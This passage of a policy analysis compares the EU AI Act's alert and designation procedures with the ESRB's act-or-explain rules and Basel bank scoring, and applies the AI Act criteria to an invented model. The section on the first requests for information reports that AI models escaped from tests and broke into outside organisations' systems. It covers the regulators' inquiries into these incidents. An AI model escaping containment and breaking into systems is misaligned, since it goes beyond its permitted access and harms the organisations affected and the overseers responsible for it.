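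The reporting rules make this worse. The AI Office must regularly tell the AI Board about the panel's requests for information and its decisions on them. It has to tell the Board about an alert only if it plans to take measures, so member states may never hear of an alert that it closed. The panel could ask for a rule requiring it to publish the number of alerts each year and their outcomes, without names or trade secrets. To add this to its rules of procedure, the panel would need the agreement of the Secretariat, and the AI Office is half of the Secretariat. The rule would still not require the AI Office to act on an alert or explain its decision.

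## Getting an answer to a warning: the European Systemic Risk Board

After the AI Act's scientific panel sends an alert, no one has to explain to it what happened next. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) also cannot compel anyone to act, but authorities that receive its recommendations must respond. The ESRB has used this rule in a long campaign about housing debt and has published grades for the responses.

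### When an authority has to answer

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) requires the ESRB to issue a warning when it identifies a significant risk to financial stability. Where appropriate, the ESRB adds a recommendation for action. Both go to public bodies, such as member states, national supervisors or the European Central Bank (ECB) in its role as a bank supervisor. The ESRB can recommend new legislation, and it can address that recommendation to the European Commission if the problem lies in EU law.

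The Article 17 duty to act or explain applies only to recommendations. The recipient must tell the European Parliament, the Council (where member governments sit), the Commission and the ESRB what it has done, and justify any inaction. Each recommendation sets its own timetable. If the ESRB decides that the recipient has neither followed the recommendation nor given an adequate reason, it confidentially informs the recipient, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant EU financial supervisors. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may also invite the ESRB's chair to present that decision, and the recipient may ask to join the discussion. The procedure has no further steps and does not include a fine.

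A warning does not require a reply, although the ESRB monitors what follows it. In September 2022, for example, the ESRB issued a general warning about the whole EU financial system, and Article 17 did not require anyone to respond. A general warning would be hard to enforce anyway, because each authority can reasonably assume it was meant mainly for others.

The ESRB's General Board can adopt a warning by a simple majority of the voting members present. It needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation, and the same majority in a separate vote to publish a warning or recommendation. Before publishing, it must inform the Council early enough for the Council to react, and tell the recipients, who may publish their own views in response.

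Some of the ESRB's influence comes from who its members are. The president of the ECB chairs it, and 27 of the 37 voting seats belong to national representatives, normally the governors of central banks. A finance minister already has to deal with these people and would find it awkward to ignore them. The drawback is that most of the votes belong to officials whose countries may receive the next recommendation.

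### The housing campaign

When households have borrowed heavily against overpriced homes, a fall in prices or a rise in interest rates can make banks lose money and households cut their spending sharply. The ESRB has assessed this risk across Europe several times, and three of its assessments led to warnings or recommendations.

| Adopted | Published | Warnings | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
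| September 2016 | November 2016 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | None |
| June 2019 | September 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden |
| December 2021 | February 2022 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Austria, Germany |

The first warnings do not seem to have achieved much. Almost three years later, the ESRB concluded that six of the eight countries had still not done enough and sent them recommendations. Of the other two, the United Kingdom was by then leaving the EU, and Austria received a recommendation five years after its warning.

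The 2019 warnings have a better record. Of the five countries warned, only Germany later received a recommendation. The ESRB (2022) judged that the other four either had no material build-up of risk or had adequate policies. The warnings may have worked, or these countries may have had less to fix.

The ESRB's recommendations included limits on what people can borrow, for instance relative to the value of the home or to their income. They also included higher capital requirements for banks' mortgages, closer monitoring of the market, and structural changes related to mortgages and housing. Limits on borrowing tend to be the hardest to get, because voters notice them. FM Magazine's *ECB confronts housing bubble with limited tools* calls mortgage caps deeply unpopular and describes the governments that the ECB must rely on as often reluctant.

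Austria adopted such limits. From August 2022, new mortgages there generally could not exceed 90% of the property's value or run for more than 35 years, and repayments could not take more than 40% of the borrower's income. Each bank could make exceptions for up to 20% of its lending. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, chose instead to strengthen banks by introducing a general capital buffer of 0.75% and a further 2% buffer for housing loans, which together preserved about €23.9 billion of capital. It did not set a limit on loans relative to property values.

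### How the ESRB graded the answers

For each round of replies, the ESRB appoints a team of assessors under its technical committee, which consists mainly of central bankers and supervisors. At least two assessors examine each country, and none grades their own authority. They discuss the draft findings with the country before settling the grade. The six countries that received recommendations in 2019 went through three rounds.

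| Country | March 2021 | February 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| Denmark | Fully compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
| Finland | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Fully compliant |
| Luxembourg | Fully compliant | Fully compliant | Fully compliant |
| Netherlands | Partially compliant | Partially compliant | Largely compliant |
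| Sweden | Fully compliant | Largely compliant | Fully compliant |

The ESRB's *Compliance report* (2024) graded Austria and Germany fully compliant in the first assessment of their replies. That brought the totals across the two sets of recommendations to nine grades of fully compliant, seven of largely compliant and four of partially compliant. No country received either of the two lower overall grades, which are for inadequate action. Compliance was similarly good with a separate ESRB recommendation on how countries should set capital buffers that vary with the economic cycle. According to JD Supra, the second assessment of that recommendation found every recipient fully or largely compliant.

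These grades make the countries' conduct look better than it was. The ESRB's *Summary compliance report* (2021) covers 17 requests (the ESRB calls them sub-recommendations), and the countries had acted on only seven. The assessors accepted the explanation for not acting on eight of the other ten. In Denmark and Sweden, the only action that counted was monitoring the housing market, which the assessors rated largely compliant, but they still rated both countries fully compliant overall.

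The reason is the scoring method, which the 2024 report sets out in full. A country gets 1 point for content if it fully complies with a request, 0.5 if it partially complies, and 1 if it does nothing but gives a sufficient explanation. Content makes up three-quarters of the score. The rest depends equally on whether the country reported properly and whether its response was proportionate. Suppose two countries get full marks for reporting and proportionality. One does nothing and defends the decision well, so it scores 1 and can be graded fully compliant. The other carries out half of what the ESRB asked, so it scores 0.5 × ¾ + ¼ = 0.625, which is only partially compliant.

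This is consistent with the law, since a country that gives a good reason has met its duty under Article 17. There was a good reason in 2020, because tighter lending rules could have deepened the pandemic downturn. But the grade mostly measures whether the country answered properly, and a reader who sees "fully compliant" would probably assume that the country had done what the ESRB asked.

Germany's grade shows how much depends on what the assessors accept as an explanation. To justify setting no limit on loans relative to property values, the German authorities relied mainly on data from a single credit broker, which showed the average new loan falling from 83% of the property's value in 2019 to 73% in the second half of 2022. The assessors noted that the broker's customers might not represent the market, but they accepted the explanation, partly because other surveys were consistent with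 it. They also accepted Germany's argument that its data were too inconsistent to justify a limit on loans relative to income, although the same data suggested that repayments were taking a growing share of borrowers' incomes. An authority can therefore use its own poor data as an excuse for not acting. The remedy is to require better data before the next round, which Germany had begun to collect.

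Repeating the assessment seems to have been more useful than any single grade. By the third round, in the ESRB's *Compliance report* (2023), the countries had acted on 13 of 18 requests, though the list of requests had changed somewhat, so this count is not strictly comparable with the earlier one. In 2021, during the pandemic, the assessors had accepted Denmark's explanation for falling short on two requests. Denmark had still not tightened its rules enough to satisfy them by the third round, so they graded it materially non-compliant on both, and its overall grade fell to partially compliant.

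Still, the final grades also have gaps. Finland became fully compliant in the third round based on a single request. The assessors could not grade the other because it depended on legal changes that Finland had not made.

### Would the countries have acted anyway?

The ESRB's reports describe what countries did after receiving a recommendation, but they were not designed to measure how much of it the recommendation caused. Luxembourg is the clearest example. The ESRB recommended a legal framework for limits on mortgage borrowing and gave Luxembourg its top grade for creating one. But according to the news outlet Delano, such a framework had already been proposed when the recommendation came out and only awaited adoption.

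The timing in Austria and Germany looks more like influence. Both countries announced new measures after the ESRB adopted its recommendations in December 2021 and before it published them ten weeks later. Austria had been under a warning for five years without having to answer it, but had binding limits in force eight months after a recommendation that required an answer. However, both governments could see the same rise in house prices as the ESRB. Germany may also have been working on its capital requirements before the recommendation arrived, since a large package takes time to prepare. The ESRB may have affected only the timing of the announcements, if the governments preferred to announce their plans before the criticism became public.

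Comparing countries that received a recommendation with those that did not would give a misleading estimate of the recommendation's effect, because the ESRB picks countries with high risks and weak policies. These countries may have more reason to act than others, or more political resistance to acting. It would be better to compare countries with similar risks and policies where only some received a recommendation, but there should be few of these because the ESRB tries to treat similar countries alike. A researcher could also check whether countries were more likely to act just after a recommendation than just before it, but would need to know when each government began planning its measures, which the announcement date does not show.

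Up to 2022, the risk itself mostly did not fall. The ESRB found that vulnerabilities remained elevated in all six countries that had received recommendations in 2019. House prices had kept rising in most of them, in some cases faster. When the market turned, the ESRB warned against taking this as a sign that the underlying problems had eased. This doesn't prove that the measures failed, since prices might have risen further without them, but it does mean that a good grade doesn't show that people are safer.

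### What the AI Act leaves out

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, wording that alone would let it ignore the panel. The Commission's implementing regulation narrows this freedom by requiring the AI Office to decide on each alert, but it does not add a duty to reply. The secure interface for alerts must include a function for closing them, so the panel will presumably learn that an alert has been closed, though not necessarily why.

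| | ESRB recommendation | AI Act alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who may speak | The General Board, by two-thirds of the votes cast | The scientific panel, by a majority of all its members |
| Who must answer | The authority that receives it, by reporting its actions and justifying any inaction | Nobody; the AI Office must decide whether to take measures |
| Deadline | Set in each recommendation; 16 months for the first replies in the 2019 series | Two weeks from a complete alert |
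| Publication | A separate vote, again by two-thirds | No express rule |
| Follow-up | The ESRB assesses the answer, sometimes in several rounds | None required once the AI Office closes the alert |

The AI Act's procedure is much faster than the ESRB's. Seven years passed between the first housing warnings and the final grades in 2023, and a procedure that slow for AI would end long after the model in question had become obsolete. The ESRB's procedure is stronger after the decision, because the authority has to defend it and may have to do so again later.

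The AI Office does not have to give reasons for closing an alert, which looks more like an omission than a principle. It must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information or refuses to let national authorities use the panel's experts, and closing an alert about a possibly dangerous model is more serious than either refusal.

### Should the AI Office have to explain itself?

A duty to act or explain would leave the AI Office free to close an alert, so it would be compatible with the word "may" in Article 90. The Commission could probably introduce this duty by amending the implementing regulation rather than the Act. Until then, the AI Office can give reasons voluntarily.

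Suppose the panel sends an alert about a model that seems unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and the AI Office closes the alert because the model performed poorly at attacking a defended network. With a written reply, the panel would know which result led to the decision and could send a new alert if a later version did better. The AI Office would also have a record to consult when a similar model appeared. Without one, the panel could only guess whether the AI Office had found the evidence weak, lacked the staff to check it, or disagreed about what counts as dangerous.

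The answer would also need to go to someone outside the Commission. The ESRB's recipients report to the European Parliament and the Council as well as to the ESRB. A reply sent only to the panel would put little pressure on the AI Office, which helps run the panel's secretariat. A copy should at least go to the member states on the AI Board.

One objection to requiring a written answer to every alert is that panel members could use alerts tactically. Members who disagree with the AI Office's priorities could keep the Office's small staff busy writing replies. A company could feed the panel damaging evidence about a competitor for the same reason. To guard against this, the panel could follow the ESRB, which can warn by a simple majority but needs two-thirds to demand an answer. The panel could keep the present majority for ordinary alerts and require two-thirds for those that call for a reply,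 which would mean 40 votes instead of 31 if all 60 members took part. The higher threshold would make frivolous demands less likely, but it would also make it harder to get an answer about a model on which the experts are divided, when the AI Office's reasons might be especially useful.

Replies could also disclose dangerous details. Explaining why a model's biological knowledge falls just short of alarming might reveal what is missing. Financial authorities have a similar problem, because a public warning about a weak bank can start a run on it. The European Parliament and Council dealt with this by separating the duty to answer from the decision to publish, and the same separation would work for most alerts. Even then, most panel members could see only a summary of any reply that relied on confidential company documents.

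The hardest objection to answer is that experts might soften their alerts. An alert that requires the AI Office to defend itself publicly creates more conflict, so members who want to keep a good relationship with the office may ask for something it can easily grant. The ESRB's grades give some reason to worry about this, because a request to monitor a market is much easier to satisfy than a request to limit mortgages, yet both count as requests. If the panel asked the AI Office to "keep the model under review", the office could comply fully and change nothing. Requiring each alert to name a specific test or document would make softening easier to spot, though members could still choose an easy test.

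The AI Office could also come to rely on standard replies, much as an authority can keep telling the ESRB that its data are inconclusive. Denmark's experience suggests a partial remedy: each reply could include a date, or an event such as an open release, at which the AI Office must check whether its reasons still hold. The check would have to happen within months because models change quickly.

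## Assessing and designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can respond to an alert about a model, or to its own staff's suspicions, by designating the model under Article 52(4) of the AI Act "on the basis of criteria set out in Annex XIII". The article does not specify how much evidence the Commission needs, how long it may take, or how strongly the criteria must favour designation.

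No designation of this kind is publicly known as of early December 2026. One would be hard to keep secret for long, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. ChatGPT was designated in August 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) explains that it had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU, the point at which that law imposes extra duties on online services. The designation applied to the service and did not settle whether any model behind ChatGPT poses a systemic risk under the AI Act.

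The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change Article 52. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 labels every amended passage, and Article 52 has no label. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes changes to other parts of the Act, mainly later dates for high-risk AI systems and new prohibitions on systems that generate sexual images without consent. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while lawmakers were still negotiating, found that the delays did not directly affect the investigative powers in Articles 91 to 93.

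### What the model has to match

To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to a reference level, which the Act describes in two ways. Article 51 refers to high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's text of Recital 111 refers to capabilities or impact "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold".

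The difference would have mattered little when few models exceeded 10^25 operations and those few were the best available. Now an older model that barely crossed the threshold may be far behind the leaders, and a small, efficient model could easily match it without being close to the best.

The power makes more sense under the recital's comparison, since it would be odd to regulate a large model and ignore a smaller one that can do the same things. Article 51 also gives this comparison some support, because it presumes that every model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities. But a provider could reply that the presumption is only a shortcut, and that the definition still refers to the most advanced models. The Commission would be wise to make both comparisons in any decision, so that the outcome does not depend on how a court reads one phrase.

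### The seven criteria, applied to an invented model

Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Suppose the Commission is considering Tarnholt-3, a model that the fictional company Tarnholt has sold through its own website since February 2026.

| Annex XIII criterion | What the Commission finds about Tarnholt-3 |
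|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 50 billion |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), an eighth of them written by a larger model |
| (c) Training compute | 4 × 10^24 operations |
| (d) Types of input and output | Reads text and images, writes text |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | 69% on a set of hard tests; three older models in the systemic-risk category score 66%, 71% and 73%, and the best current model scores 90%. It can work alone for several hours with a browser and a code editor |
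| (f) Reach in the internal market | 14,000 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) Registered end-users | 300,000 |

Tarnholt's technical documentation should give the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values that a model learns in training. That number can mislead because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. The size of the data set can also mislead, because a developer can inflate it by repeating text. The quality of the data matters more, but there is no agreed unit for it, so the Commission would have to look at where the text came from and how Tarnholt filtered it.

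Compute largely combines these two figures. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that compute is typically proportional to parameters multiplied by training examples, and call it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which for Tarnholt-3 gives

6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations.

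The remaining 10^24 comes from synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. Under the guidance in the European Commission's answers to companies' questions, a provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. If a model with 400 billion parameters wrote 1.25 trillion tokens for Tarnholt, that took

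2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.25 × 10^12) = 10^24 operations.

The provider does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model, even if that model is far above the threshold. Tarnholt-3 may have learned a good deal from a training run that is not counted in its total. If Tarnholt published the synthetic data, the total would fall to 3 × 10^24 without any change to the model.

The Commission can check the main figure against the hardware. If Tarnholt rented 2,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 3 × 10^24 operations would take about 43 days. Invoices for 145 days would suggest a total near 10^25, and Tarnholt would have to explain how it used the chips for the other 102 days.

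**Inputs and outputs.** Officials can identify most of a model's input and output types by using it. Annex XIII mentions unusual types of data, such as biological sequences. It also refers to thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each type of input and output, but the Act does not set any. A product description can understate what a model handles. A DNA sequence is a string of letters, so a text model may be able to work with it even if its developer doesn't advertise this. A model with more types of output isn't necessarily more dangerous. For example, one that makes pictures and music may be less worrying than one that only writes code.

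The **benchmarks and evaluations** criterion comes closest to measuring capability directly. It covers how many tasks a model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The European Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation.

A model may score much higher on the same test with more time or better tools, so the Commission should test Tarnholt-3 and the comparison models under the same conditions. An average can also hide the result that matters most. If Tarnholt-3 were weak at history but as good as the leading models at breaking into networks, an average of 69% would make it look less dangerous than it is.

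The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once it reaches 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Tarnholt-3 has well over that number, but the presumption covers only this criterion. If it were sufficient for designation, an ordinary translation model with enough customers might face the same safety duties as the most capable models.

The number is also low, since 14,000 is about one in 2,000 of the EU's roughly 30 million businesses. The Act does not define a registered business user, so dormant accounts might count, as might several accounts belonging to one company. It counts users to whom the model "has been made available", which, read literally, would include every business customer of a cloud service that added the model to its catalogue, even if none of them ever used it. The count can also understate the model's reach, because a single business user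 may build the model into a product with thousands of customers of its own. The Commission should ask how many accounts were active last month and what the largest customers do with the model.

**End-users.** Annex XIII sets no threshold for this criterion. Tarnholt-3's 300,000 registered users seem few compared with the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million, although that law counts users of a service rather than a model. Registration counts also leave out people who use the model inside another company's app or download an open copy, so this criterion works best for models like Tarnholt-3 that people mostly use through the provider's own website.

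### What follows from the missing weights

Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider all seven criteria but does not rank them, and Recital 111 calls only for an "overall assessment". The Commission can therefore designate a model even if several criteria weigh against doing so, as long as it has taken them into account.

Giving each criterion the same weight would be a poor way to assess the models Article 52(4) is meant to catch. Three of the seven criteria mostly measure the size of the training run, and a model below the threshold will usually score low on all three. Suppose officials score Tarnholt-3 from 0 to 1 on each criterion, according to how closely it resembles models in the systemic-risk category, and require an average of 0.6 to designate it. They give it 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 on those three criteria, then 0.6 for inputs and outputs, 0.9 for evaluations, 1.0 for business reach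 and 0.2 for end-users. The average is 0.57, so they would not designate it.

The average of all seven scores is 0.57, so Tarnholt-3 is not designated. If officials instead combine the first three into a single score of 0.43, the average of the resulting five scores is 0.63, and they designate it. But if they compare Tarnholt-3 with the best current model, its evaluation score might be 0.6 instead of 0.9, which would bring the five-score average back down to 0.57.

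These scores are invented, and the Commission does not have to use scores. But officials who weigh the criteria informally make the same choices without writing them down. A provider then cannot predict the result, and a court can review little beyond whether the Commission got its facts right, considered every criterion and gave reasons that support its conclusion. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by publishing guidance on how it will weigh the criteria, which would also help it treat similar models alike. Article 52(4) also allows it to amend Annex XIII by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

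### How the Commission gets its evidence

The AI Office usually begins with a technical compliance dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The Commission's first formal power is to request information under Article 91. It can demand the documentation that a provider must already keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information the Commission wants and set a deadline. According to Stan, refusing a request, giving a misleading answer and blocking an evaluation are separate grounds for a fine.

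The Act requires a provider's ordinary technical file to record the model's parameters, training data, compute and types of input and output, so the file should cover the first four criteria. It does not have to include user numbers, and only providers of models with systemic risk must document their evaluations in detail. The file is therefore weakest on capability and reach, which matter most for a model below the threshold. Providers of open-source models below the threshold may have no file, because they are exempt from the requirement. Tarnholt might object that it has no duty to count its users, but the Commission could answer that it needs the number to determine which duties Tarnholt has.

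The next step is an evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before starting the evaluation, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can also request access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means. The Board can also give the Commission an opinion on an alert, but it has no vote on designation.

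Article 92 allows evaluations for two purposes, and neither fits an undesignated model very well. The AI Office may check whether a provider is complying with its obligations if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of models "with systemic risk". Tarnholt-3 has not yet been designated as such a model, so on a strict reading the AI Office cannot investigate its systemic risks until the Commission designates it.

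A court might well prefer a more practical reading, because the article mentions alerts from the scientific panel as a reason to evaluate, and the panel can send them about undesignated models. Still, the AI Office would be safer collecting the evidence for a designation by other means. Tarnholt-3 is on sale, so officials can test it as paying customers. They would need Article 92 mainly for what customers cannot access, such as a version without safeguards.

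The Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment before it decides, under procedural rules that Article 94 applies from EU product-safety law. The decision must state its exact grounds. Article 52 has no grace period, so the extra duties can apply as soon as the decision takes effect. Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 are an exception, because their providers have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply with the Act. Designating one of these models now might have little effect for several months.

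### The first requests for information

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, which fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the powers were being used for the first time that week. The Commission publicly confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, and some accounts give that date for the requests themselves. A spokesman said at the time that the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

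In October, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which models from both companies had escaped from tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to the Commission's account of the scientific panel's November meeting, it asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

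By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. These inquiries concern whether the two companies assessed and reduced risks properly, so they do not test the Commission's power to use its own judgment to designate a model. They show that the Commission will follow up on voluntary answers it finds inadequate.

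### Models that are still in testing

The October questions also exposed a dispute about how early in a model's life the Act applies. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers whom Euronews consulted argued that the Act therefore doesn't cover the summer's incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

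The argument for the exemption is that the tests took place before release, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses only for research before placing them on the market. If every laboratory accident triggered the Act, the exemption would protect only research that had no accidents.

The best reply depends on what counts as one model. The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as the same model. If an earlier version was already on the market, tests of a newer one come after the model's market placement, however much the newer version has changed. This reply does not cover a model from a new run, and it rests on the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts. The public often can't tell whether two releases come from the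 same run, so the Commission may have to use Article 91 to find out.

A second reply is that an unreleased model may have left the research stage if the developer's own engineers already rely on it for their daily work. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, though it sees some uncertainty for general-purpose models. The European Commission has also indicated that the usual exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. But this reply is weaker for an accident during an evaluation, because a model that was never deliberately moved out of the test environment was arguably not in use at all.

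Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but an escaped model's accidental break-in is hard to describe as such testing, even though it happens in the real world. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory.

A stricter limit applies to designation than to the October inquiries. The Commission probably cannot designate a model that comes from a new training run, stays below the threshold and has not been released, however alarming its test results are. An early alert could still help the Commission prepare its case and decide soon after the release.

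### Two possible decisions on Tarnholt-3

Tarnholt-3 has been on the market since February, so the exemption does not protect it. Suppose a second laboratory has repeated the tests with new questions and got similar results. The Commission could give these reasons for designating it:

> Tarnholt-3 performs about as well as three models whose providers already have the additional duties. It can work for hours without supervision, browse the internet and run code, so a user with harmful intentions would need less skill and time. It has more than 10,000 registered business users, and Tarnholt has not shown that these accounts are inactive. The model is smaller than those three models and used less compute, but the Commission gives these two facts little weight because they are indirect signs of capability, and the tests measured capability more directly.

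It could also decline, using the same file:

> Tarnholt-3 matches only older models in the category and scores 21 percentage points below the best current one. The tests of unsupervised work covered ordinary software tasks and did not show that the model could carry out a serious attack. The Commission accepts the presumption of high market impact, but most business users draft and translate documents with the model and could change supplier within days. Few members of the public use it directly. Taken together, the criteria do not show capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission will reconsider if Tarnholt releases a more autonomous version, and in any case within six months.

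The case for designating Tarnholt-3 looks somewhat stronger. Apart from compute, it differs little from three models that are already subject to the duties, and the power to designate exists because compute is sometimes a misleading measure. But the case depends heavily on the recital's comparison. If a court insisted on comparing Tarnholt-3 with the best current models, the Commission would have to rely on its 14,000 business users, most of whom are translating documents.

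The refusal is right that nobody has tested whether Tarnholt-3's ability to work alone extends to attacking a defended network. The Commission should run that test, which might take a few weeks, before choosing between the two decisions, because a strong result would support designation under either comparison.

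## Correcting a score by judgment: the Basel method for global banks

Annex XIII assigns no weights to its seven criteria, so it is hard to tell how much of a designation comes from the criteria and how much from the officials applying them. Bank supervisors start from a score that outsiders can recalculate from published figures, and use judgment only to correct it. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how large a correction is, and the Basel Committee has been able to write rules for making one.

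### From balance sheets to buckets

Every year, the Committee collects data from a sample of banks. It includes the 75 largest in the world, those that were G-SIBs the year before, and any that national supervisors choose to add. The Basel Committee's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2021), a chapter of the international rulebook, sets out the calculation. It uses 13 indicators, such as the value of the payments a bank handles. For each of them:

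**Indicator score = bank's amount ÷ sample total × 10,000**

Multiplying by 10,000 expresses the bank's share in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. In the Basel Committee's figures for the end of 2024, the sample's total exposures (broadly, everything the banks had lent, invested or committed) came to €112.3 trillion. A bank with €2.8 trillion of exposures had 2.5% of the total, which gave it a score of 250.

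The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the total: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity. Interconnectedness covers what a bank and other financial firms owe each other. Substitutability covers how hard it would be for customers to replace the bank's services. Complexity depends on holdings such as derivatives and assets that are hard to value. The bank's overall score is the average of its five category scores, rounded to the nearest whole number.

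A bank that scores at least 130 is a G-SIB, and its score determines its bucket, which sets how much extra capital it needs. The Financial Stability Board's November 2026 list has 29 banks, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布，5家国有大行组别不变* (亓, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
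| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

Suppose an invented bank, Halvern, scores 250 for size, 250 for interconnectedness, 200 for substitutability, 220 for complexity and 400 for cross-border activity. Its overall score is

(250 + 250 + 200 + 220 + 400) ÷ 5 = 264,

which puts it in the 1.5% bucket. Now suppose supervisors decide that half of its cross-border business should count as domestic, because it takes place between countries that share a bank supervisor. The cross-border score falls to 200 and the overall score to

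(250 + 250 + 200 + 220 + 200) ÷ 5 = 224,

which belongs in the 1.0% bucket. If Halvern has €600 billion of risk-weighted assets, its extra capital falls from €9 billion to €6 billion. That frees €3 billion without the bank having sold a single loan.

Because scores are grouped into buckets, Halvern would save €3 billion by lowering its score by 35 points but nothing by lowering it by 34. This gives banks a reason to shrink briefly just before the year-end figures are taken, a practice known as window dressing. The Basel Committee (2026) published final rules against it in October.

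### The limits on judgment

Supervisors may add a bank that scores below 130 or move a G-SIB to another bucket. Besides reserving this supervisory overlay for exceptional cases and looking only at the damage a bank's failure would do, they must follow two further principles in SCO40:

- Their views on a country's policies, or on its arrangements for winding up failing banks (its resolution regime), should play no part.
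- They need well-documented, verifiable information, which should be qualitative as well as quantitative.

Excluding resolution regimes probably prevents some unproductive arguments, since each country could otherwise claim that its own banks are less dangerous because its authorities handle failures better. SCO40 notes that national supervisors may still impose a higher surcharge on a G-SIB without a credible resolution plan.

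For evidence, supervisors can use ancillary indicators, which are figures that banks report but that do not enter the score. They can also use information that is hard to quantify, such as a major restructuring. If a bank sold most of its foreign business in January, a supervisor could reasonably point out that its score was still based on the December figures.

The procedure starts with the data and the supervisors' comments. The Committee applies the formula mechanically, and then the relevant authorities, mainly the bank's home and host supervisors, propose adjustments. The Committee then sends its recommendations to the Financial Stability Board. Because the score comes first, anyone who wants a different result has to argue against a number that everyone can see.

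A proposal also has to make a material difference to the bank, for example by changing its surcharge. A correction that lowered Halvern's score from 264 to 240 would leave it in the same bucket, so it would normally fail this test.

A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower its own bank's capital requirement than to raise it. The reverse applies to foreign supervisors. The Committee explains this difference by saying that it sets only minimum standards. The rule also guards against home supervisors protecting their own banks and foreign supervisors burdening competitors. If a foreign supervisor fails to justify a higher requirement, the home supervisor can still impose one under national law.

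### The adjustment for the European banking union

The most prominent use of the overlay, in 2022, concerned the European banking union. The ECB supervises the largest banks in its member countries, mainly those that use the euro, and the members share a system for winding up failing banks. A loan from a bank in Paris to a company in Milan crosses a border, so it raises the bank's cross-border score. European authorities could argue that this border matters less than the one between France and Brazil.

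The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board announced a review in November 2021, and the Committee completed it on 27 May 2022 (ECB, 2022). The Committee decided to recognise the banking union's progress through supervisory judgment, without changing the formula. Supervisors would calculate a parallel score for each G-SIB headquartered in the banking union and use it to adjust the bank's bucket. Finextra's *Basel Committee progresses work on climate risk and crypto asset regulation* reports that the parallel score recognises 66% of the reduction the bank would get if business within the union counted as domestic.

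Halvern would gain nothing from this, because it would stay in the 1.5% bucket. Treating half of its cross-border business as domestic lowers its score by 40 points, but only 66% of that reduction, or 26.4 points, counts. Its parallel score is therefore 238. To drop a bucket, it would need about two-thirds of its cross-border score to come from within the union.

The rule confused even specialists. S&P Global's *Capital requirements to fall for big EU banks due to market integration* (2022) described it as a 66% reduction in the banks' existing scores. That would have left Halvern with about 90 points, well below the G-SIB cut-off.

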